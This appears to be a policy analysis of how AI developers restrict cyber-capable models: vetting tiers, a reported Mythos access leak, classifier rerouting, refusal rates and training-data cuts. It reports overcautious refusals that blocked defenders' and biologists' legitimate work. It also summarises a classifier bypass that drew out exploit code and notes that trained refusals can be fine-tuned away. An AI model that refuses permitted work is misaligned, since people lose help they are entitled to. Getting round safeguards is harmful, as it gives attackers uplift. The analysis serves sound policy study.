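OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and aimed it at a broader group from the start. By May the programme had a middle level for verified defenders and a top level for a limited group protecting critical infrastructure (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The top level came with its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less than the ordinary GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable.

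The programme has since become part of Daybreak, and OpenAI now offers these tiers:

| | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application needed | Adults, companies and governments | Business and enterprise organisations |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
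| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Normal refusals | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The exception applies to Blue users in an organisation that also has Red approval. Customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can still use it. Blue suits work such as malware analysis and checking patches, while Red adds authorised attacks and controlled vulnerability research. Approval takes effect only when an administrator switches on access, and no contract or purchase guarantees approval.

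In June, *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) contrasted Anthropic's small cohort with OpenAI's argument for broad distribution and graduated safeguards. For individuals, that contrast has since partly reversed. An independent researcher with Defense access can use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 for security work, but one with Blue access still gets the normal refusals from OpenAI's newest models. Neither company has published how often its models refuse work at each tier, so it is hard to tell which researcher can do more.

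### Publishing the tools instead

DARPA, the US military's research agency, took the opposite approach in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams competed to build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The finalists released their systems as open source, so both volunteer projects and intruders can run them without asking permission.

The spillover from that release was probably modest at first, because the published systems were software built around language models and didn't give anyone a stronger model. But users can connect the systems to better models as those appear, so the uplift from publishing can grow for years. Google found that China-linked attackers have already adopted AI agents that security testers released for defence.

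Open publication has a clear advantage over both companies' programmes because people don't need to be on an access list to use the tool. It is also more suitable for a tool that patches software than for one that only attacks it, since intruders have little use for repairs. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt suggest that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, consider using the competition's systems to secure government software.

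### Whether vetting can find the attackers

Selective access depends on a developer being able to tell defenders from attackers. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team access needs outside evidence, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can instead offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference.

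These checks make it harder to pose as a defender. But they only establish who an applicant is, so a real security tester can still misuse the tool. A state-backed group could also pass them by registering a company and waiting a year.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are hostile. A process that refuses 95% of the hostile applicants and 10% of the honest ones lets in five attackers and turns away 990 defenders. A stricter process that refuses 99% of the hostile applicants and 30% of the honest ones lets in one attacker and turns away 2,970 defenders. The stricter process therefore excludes four more attackers and 1,980 more defenders. That could be worthwhile for a tool that builds exploits against anything, but a terrible choice for a tool that reviews code. The calculation supports raising the requirements with each tier, as both companies do.

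One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how much the most permissive access depends on trust. A user asks for an exploit to be tested on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers safer checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack after trying it on a practice server. Nothing in the request proves that the user owns the website, so OpenAI relies on stronger verification beforehand and monitoring afterwards. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse.

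Some applicants are hard to classify even if they are honest. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic promises more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because those customers could repurpose the tool. An intelligence agency may want a flaw repaired in its own country's systems but left open in another's, so neither "defender" nor "attacker" fully describes it.

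### Whether access stays where the developer granted it

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of outsiders used Mythos Preview in April 2026, starting on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks.

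David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that a leak was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. (He also concluded that China must already have the model, for which he offered no evidence beyond the leak itself.)

His first point is easy to check with rough numbers. If 200 organisations each have 25 users, and each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is

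1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

For a single organisation with 25 users, the chance is only 2.5%. Caps on users therefore lower the risk a lot for each organisation, but much less for the programme as a whole. The developer has to plan for an intruder gaining access at some point. The harm then depends on how quickly the developer notices and how much the intruder can do in the meantime.

A stolen login is less serious than a stolen model because the developer still runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for odd behaviour and cut the user off. If thieves copied the model, they could run it indefinitely. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricting a model makes it a more attractive target, and that its security depends on contractors and partner organisations as well as the developer.

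The companies have tightened their rules since April. Applicants for Anthropic's Red Team tier must attest to background checks, phishing-resistant logins, and controls on outgoing network traffic. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must connect from an approved network address. These measures should make casual sharing much harder, though a determined insider could still misuse their legitimate access.

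Another option is to prevent users from instructing the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give customers only a finished result, such as an alert or a suggested patch, so customers can't ask it for an exploit. However, attackers can also use a list of flaws, and the rule that customers may scan only code they own is hard to apply to open-source code, which anyone can copy.

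### Whether access leads to fixes

Companies repaired their own code quickly with Glasswing's help, but volunteer maintainers fell behind. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a head start is worth little unless somebody uses it to help the defenders who lack money and staff. They compare selective access to a pandemic lockdown, which doesn't cure anyone but gives people time to make and distribute a vaccine. In this comparison, the vaccine is tools for patching, ranking flaws and keeping track of equipment. Governments would have to decide who needs these tools most, pay for turning AI models into products that a water utility can run, and send engineers to install them.

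There are good reasons to doubt that access will be enough. A utility needs staff who can supervise an AI tool and integrate it without interrupting supply. Security vendors also have little incentive to design products for small, poorly funded customers with unusual systems.

Cost is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A budget that would let a small model check every system in a hospital network would pay for Mythos to check about 4% of them. If the small model can find most of the flaws that attackers use, the hospital may be safer using it on every system. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also want AI systems that recommend other protections when an operator can't install a patch, which access to a vulnerability finder doesn't provide.

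Even a well-placed government agency can be slow to benefit from selective access. CISA, which coordinates the defence of American civilian networks, did not receive full access to Mythos Preview until around 10 June, two months after Glasswing began. A week later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House.

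Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. In June it named checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck, and promised to shift its support from finding flaws to getting repairs written and installed. Its later $35 million fund gives priority to patching and automation, but it awards credits for using Claude. Glasswing had launched with $4 million in donations to open-source groups, far less than it offered in credits. The donations may have been more useful than the credits to maintainers who are short of time.

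### How long the head start lasts

Defenders lose their head start when attackers have a comparable model that nobody supervises, and open-weight models are the most obvious way to get one. Based on past trends, Ee and Kraprayoon place open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

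If the estimate that open models lag by eight months is right, the head start that began with Mythos Preview on 7 April will end around 7 December 2026. Only the first partners got the full eight months. Defenders who got access later had a much shorter head start, because they spent part of that time waiting.

| Defender first got access to a Mythos-class model | Head start if open models trail by 3 months | By 7 months | By 8 months |
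|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April (first Glasswing partners) | 3 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 2 June (second group) | 1 month | 5 months | 6 months |
| 6 October (expanded programme) | −3 months | 1 month | 2 months |

In the worst case, a defender who joined in October would have been three months behind attackers who used open models.

Repairs take up much of the time that is left. Suppose a partner needs 30 days to find a flaw and the maintainers need 90 days to patch it. At Lohn and Jackson's rate of about 100 days to install half of all patches, about 58% of machines would be patched by the end of the eight months if the partner started in April, and 38% if it started on 2 June. A company that started in April and found and fixed flaws in its own product within 30 days would reach 77%, leaving nearly a quarter of machines unpatched.

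Defenders keep some of their advantage because developers keep improving the restricted models. Partners who move from Mythos Preview to its successors can again be the first to search for flaws that only the newest model finds. If the lag stays at eight months, they have an eight-month lead on each new batch of flaws. This helps well-staffed companies most. An overloaded maintainer who is still working through the flaws from April gains little when a better model finds more in November.

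All these estimates come from general comparisons of AI models. An open model could match Mythos at answering questions or writing code and still be worse at building exploits, which would give defenders more time. But a single theft or careless release could end the head start immediately. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt describe its scores on cybersecurity tests as close to Mythos's level, though Epoch AI found a wider gap. Without the safeguards OpenAI put on GPT-5.5, Anthropic's restrictions would have given defenders a head start of a few weeks.

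### Who gets left out

Glasswing's first members were mostly large American companies, which already had some of the best security teams in the world. Small businesses, volunteer maintainers and poorer countries had to wait. They may have become less secure in the meantime, since attackers can study the patches that partners publish.

Security requirements that sound reasonable for a bank can exclude a small clinic. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived access keys, even for its lowest tier. American states have also struggled to get access. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that the company invited states and other government agencies to join a group limited to 100 members.

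An organisation's location can also count against it. Anthropic considers the local legal environment and the risk that somebody diverts the tool or forces the organisation to hand over its access. This is a sensible precaution, since a government that can seize a hospital's account can use it for attacks, but the hospital may lose out on access because of a government it didn't choose.

The developers' best reply is that they chose partners by how many people depend on each one. A repair to Windows or Linux helps a poor school as well as a rich bank, and no school could have made that repair itself. This argument is convincing for shared software, but such repairs don't help much with the school's own badly configured network, or with patches that the school never installs.

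Both companies have also widened access. Individual researchers and maintainers can now apply to Anthropic's Defense tier or OpenAI's Blue tier, and OpenAI offers selected open-source maintainers credits and a tool that finds flaws and proposes patches. Anthropic hopes that putting Mythos in existing security products will bring it to hospitals and utilities that would never apply for it. By October, Anthropic had addressed much of the complaint about individuals, at least on paper. The complaint about poorer countries is harder to answer, and Ee and Kraprayoon think allies abroad will need engineers and working tools as well as accounts.

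### Who decides who may defend themselves

Some critics object mainly to AI companies deciding who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Access has become a commercial advantage, and Glasswing's launch partners include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that were left out. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn money from programmes they present as a public service. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days.

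The companies have not claimed that they should decide alone forever. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be best placed to do such work. OpenAI's approach is to expand access as it gets better at verifying who people are and whether they have permission for what they are doing.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to take a larger part, because it has classified intelligence about threats and knows which systems its own missions depend on. They propose that officials:

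- set up a task force to identify where early access would do the most good;
- negotiate agreements with AI developers that cover cheap models as well as the strongest ones;
- search the government's own custom software, which no Glasswing partner is responsible for;
- write standards for automated defence and test it on federal networks.

The government has since acted on some of these ideas. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. It also creates a voluntary arrangement that lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and choose those partners with officials. Involving officials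 could bring in smaller defenders that the companies overlooked. But if open models keep improving during those 30 days, private defenders lose up to a month of their head start.

The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, to reduce duplicate scanning and coordinate patches. In July the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had begun taking in and prioritising reports. This coordination addresses the shortage of repairs more directly than another list of approved users would, but the announcement gives no figures on repairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury, which leads the work, had not specifically requested money to run it in the next budget. A central store of sensitive flaws is also an obvious target for attackers.

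The government already had considerable power over access. On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, it barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

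On 26 June officials allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. There were more than 100 of them, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Officials lifted the controls four days later, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was then still working with the government to restore access for other partners at home and abroad. A foreign electricity company that relies on an American model for its defence therefore has to worry about losing it in a dispute unrelated to its own conduct.

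On 4 August leading AI companies agreed to the voluntary framework that the order had called for, but the administration decided to keep the text private. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the talks, that the framework applies only to closed models. The government can thus help choose who gets a head start, but the framework does nothing to prolong it, because open models will probably end it.

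The text was still secret in mid-October. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Bringing in officials was supposed to make the choice of defenders more accountable, but for now a utility denied early access may be unable to find out whether the company or the government turned it down, or what it would have to change to be accepted.

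## Limits on what a released tool can do

Selective access works only if the developer picks the right people and they keep their logins safe. Restricted deployment limits the tool itself, so that an impostor who gets through the vetting still gets less out of it. Developers have four main ways to do this:

- make the tool refuse risky requests, or send them to a weaker model;
- leave hazardous material out of its training;
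- build a narrow tool whose output is mainly protective;
- hold back a tool, or something it has found.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* argues for using several safeguards at once. Attack and defence often rely on the same knowledge, so neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users is enough alone.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate AI systems called *classifiers* look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means using a model's answers to train a rival model. If a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic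 tells the user. Glasswing's members got Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the hacking safeguards.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on building exploits or other offensive tasks. Outsiders competing for a reward spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way past the classifiers, although the British government's AI Security Institute made some progress in a short trial. Anthropic thinks preventing every bypass is probably impossible, so it aims to make bypasses slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

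Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this *safety margin*, someone who gets slightly past the classifiers still reaches nothing dangerous. According to Anthropic, the bypass that led to the American export controls in June reached only this margin. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

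The bypass therefore gave attackers almost no extra capability. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier's larger safety margin may make serious bypasses harder, but it also interrupts more routine coding and debugging, including defenders' daily work.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement in later versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again describes the two as sharing one underlying model. Fable has strong hacking and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly in other work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards were triggered. It gives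 only Mythos's scores on hacking tests, so a buyer can't tell how much hacking ability Fable loses.

The same page shows a problem with rerouting. On one of the hacking tests, the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, a restricted model from the previous generation, scored 61.7%. Rerouting requests to a weaker model is safe only while that model can't do much harm. Opus now needs strong safeguards, and security teams have to apply for access to its advanced hacking abilities too.

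One of Fable 5's two safeguards against capability spillover checks for distillation, which could let rivals copy some of the model's ability. The check may not have worked well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that an American official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using Fable's answers to improve its Kimi K3 model.

The other safeguard restricts help with developing frontier language models. Silicon Canals called the original version "silent" and reported that it drew sharper criticism than the false alarms. Anthropic says in a revised system card (its report on the model's abilities and risks) that such requests now go to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards. Training models to be safer involves many of the same methods as training them to be more powerful, so this safeguard probably obstructs some safety research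 as well.

### How much the refusals hold back

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) reports a more direct test of the company's own restrictions, which measured how often its models completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as combining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
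| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber differ mostly in which requests they will carry out. OpenAI made the cyber model by giving Sol extra training, which improved some of its skills. But Sol did better than the cyber model on a test of finding and reporting flaws and, at least within the standard limit of 300 turns, on the harder of two exploit-building tests. Sol therefore already has much of the dangerous ability.

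Blue access removes the filters around Sol, yet the model completes only half a percentage point more of these requests, so nearly all of the remaining protection comes from training the model to refuse. A thief who copied the model would escape the filters but not the trained refusals, although Zhuo and colleagues warn that attackers can remove those with further training.

OpenAI designed this test itself. It measures how often a model goes along with a request, so it is good evidence that an ordinary user who asks for an attack will nearly always fail, but much weaker evidence about how much a skilled group could eventually get if it kept trying.

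OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* lists activities that stay blocked even for vetted users, including stealing passwords, deploying malicious software and attacking other people's systems. The same limits would apply to someone using an approved tester's stolen account.

### What refusals cost defenders

Many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models last summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI accepts that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Vetting users did not fully solve this. GPT-5.5-Cyber still failed to complete 43% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and approved researchers complained of persistent refusals.

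Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions sounds reassuring, but it is an average over all users. Suppose that 4% of sessions involve security work and the classifiers interrupt every one of them, along with 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be

4% + (1% × 96%) = 4.96%.

Anthropic could then truthfully report a rate below 5% even if Fable 5 never answered a defender. The true rate for defenders is probably much lower than 100%, but the average doesn't show that.

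Biologists had similar trouble. At launch, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and Silicon Canals complained that Fable 5 could not even explain what a prion is. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic later narrowed them, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concedes that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to Opus 5.

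Rerouting also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic keeps all traffic with the model for 30 days. Anthropic keeps those records to spot attacks spread over many requests, but a security firm may have equally good reasons not to share a client's unpatched flaws.

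One of the developers' replies is that Fable 5 gave defenders something extra and took nothing away. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody has to use Fable and that Opus 4.8 stayed available on its old terms. This is a good answer to anyone who compares Fable 5 with what the public had in May, but it is less convincing to a small company worried about attackers with better tools than Opus.

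They also promise that the errors will become rarer. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes an Anthropic representative who expected some harmless requests to be blocked at first and said the company was working on improvements. But the June classifier made false alarms more common. Anthropic widened the safety margin again for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, but it also reduced unintended blocks below their level at Fable 5's launch. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

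Defenders whose work triggers the safeguards can apply for fuller access, which is probably the best reply to the objection that safeguards hinder defenders. This works for a security firm that has time to apply, but a volunteer who gets a report of a serious flaw on a Friday evening needs help before the application is approved.

Refusals do more good than harm only while the restricted model is clearly better than anything attackers can use without restrictions. If an open-weight model could do the same work, criminals would switch to it. Defenders could switch too, but many would lose time finding that out, and some employers would not allow it. Developers should therefore relax their limits on a task once unrestricted models can do it well, though Anthropic did the opposite in June.

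### Leaving hacking material out of training

Users can remove an open-weight model's filters and refusals, so its developer has more reason to limit what the model learns. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models tried to exploit real software flaws.

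| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts reduced the new model's gain over K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. An attacker with a long list of similar flaws could make up the difference by trying 112 of them instead of 100. The loss would matter more if the missing tasks were the hardest and most valuable ones.

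The small effect makes sense if exploiting software is mostly ordinary programming skill. A model that understands how a program manages memory, and can test an idea and correct its mistakes, can work out a lot without having read about attacks. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming skill, and the released version scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Removing training material should work better for dangers that depend on rare facts, since general ability is less likely to make up for missing facts.

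Moonshot said it aimed not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own count it succeeded, because the released model, K3.1 Pro, scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, while the uncut version would have scored above it. An attacker who could already download V4.1-Flash may gain little from K3.1 Pro. But this is a weak standard for the industry as a whole, because if each developer only has to stay below the best open rival, the least careful developer sets the limit for everyone.

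The cuts matter partly because Moonshot's other safeguards have been weak. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to NIST, the American standards agency. On a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 was limited mainly by its ability, and its successor is far more capable on Moonshot's test.

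Moonshot can't change the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded, whereas Fable's developer can tighten its classifiers the day after someone finds a bypass. Users can also train their copies of K3.1 Pro on attack material from elsewhere, and nobody has reported how much of the lost 9.5 points that would restore. The decision to publish therefore has to be based on the ability that remains after the cuts, plus whatever users could add back. An 81% success rate on real flaws is high by that standard, though the same ability also helps defenders who can't afford a restricted model.

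### Tools that mainly repair

A tool that returns safer code helps an attacker less than one that finds flaws. Google DeepMind's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, is an agent that drafts patches, tests them and passes the promising ones to human reviewers. Google reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months.

*The Great Refactor* is a 2025 proposal, published by the American think tank Institute for Progress, to use AI to rewrite widely used old code in Rust. Rust is *memory-safe*, meaning it normally prevents a program from reading or overwriting memory it shouldn't touch. Older languages such as C leave this to the programmer. Google and Microsoft have each traced roughly 70% of serious flaws in major products to memory errors like these. The proposal's goal is to secure 100 million lines of code by 2030.

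Projects of that size no longer look far-fetched. Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 completed a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. (That was a migration within one codebase, which is probably easier than translating C into Rust.)

A patch usually reveals the flaw it fixes. If a repair changes five lines of a 50,000-line program, an attacker can see which 0.01% of the code to read. A tool that drafts patches therefore gives attackers much of what a flaw-finding tool would, but only after a repair exists. That order helps people who update quickly but can hurt people who update slowly or never.

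A complete rewrite reveals much less about the old program's flaws, because every line changes and nobody has to identify which of the old ones were dangerous. People who keep the old version stay exposed, but attackers learn only that it may have memory errors, which they could guess from the language it was written in.

CodeMender can also make changes that fall between a patch and a rewrite. Google had it add annotations to libwebp, an image library in which attackers had exploited a memory flaw in 2023. The annotations make the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, insert checks that stop code from going outside its allotted memory. Adding them throughout a library protects against many flaws at once without pointing to any particular one.

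| Output of the tool | What an attacker learns | What still limits the protection |
|---|---|---|
| List of flaws | Where the flaws are | Somebody has to write and install every fix |
| Patch | Where one flaw was | Users have to install it |
| Added memory checks | Little about any one flaw | Some flaws have other causes |
| Rewrite in a memory-safe language | Little about any one flaw | Reviewers have to check a whole new program |

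Reviewing the new code could be the biggest obstacle to rewriting. Maintainers who are already behind on five-line patches won't easily check 50,000 new lines, possibly in a language they don't know. The new program may also behave slightly differently from the old one and break software that depends on it. Memory safety doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, such as the one behind the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals built with AI.

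These tools restrict only what the user receives, and the underlying system can do more. CodeMender, for example, runs on Google's general-purpose Gemini models. An agent has to understand a flaw to draft a good patch, and often has to trigger the flaw to make sure the patch works. If a developer published the whole agent, an attacker could stop it before the repair stage and keep the diagnosis. The restriction works best if the developer runs the tool and hands over only the finished code.

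Rewriting tools also carry some risk of capability spillover. A rewriting project needs automatic tests of whether the new program behaves like the old one, and those tests would be excellent training material for any coding model. But AI companies already invest heavily in coding, so the project would probably add little. A good rewriting tool would help attackers less than a better flaw finder would, which is a strong reason to fund it instead, provided some of the money pays for reviewers.

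### Holding back a tool or a finding

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model after safety tests showed that it had reached critical hacking ability, Axios reported. OpenAI has since released Astra, with normal refusals for most users. Anthropic had likewise withheld Mythos-level ability from the public for two months while it built Fable's classifiers. Withholding a model fully prevents misuse by customers for as long as it lasts, but it also denies the model to defenders outside the programme.

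Withholding a model does not protect it from theft. If Moonshot kept the version of K3.1 Pro that solved 90.5% of its tasks, someone who stole it would get everything the company had tried to keep out of the open release. A developer can also use a withheld model in its own research, so delaying its release does more to limit attacker uplift than to prevent capability spillover.

Developers can also withhold findings. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, it described in detail a serious Chrome flaw that the model had found and Google had already fixed. It did not name the products whose flaws had not yet been fixed. Those flaws included at least five in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database, and more than 400 in an operating system kernel, the core part that controls the hardware.

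Even when such an announcement doesn't name the vulnerable software, attackers learn from it that at least one of the few popular databases has a flaw that lets someone run code remotely. They may be able to afford to search them all with a capable agent. Administrators get the same hint but can do less with it, since they don't know whether their own database is vulnerable. OpenAI could have used only the Chrome flaw to show what its model can do, and left out the others until the makers of the affected software had released patches.
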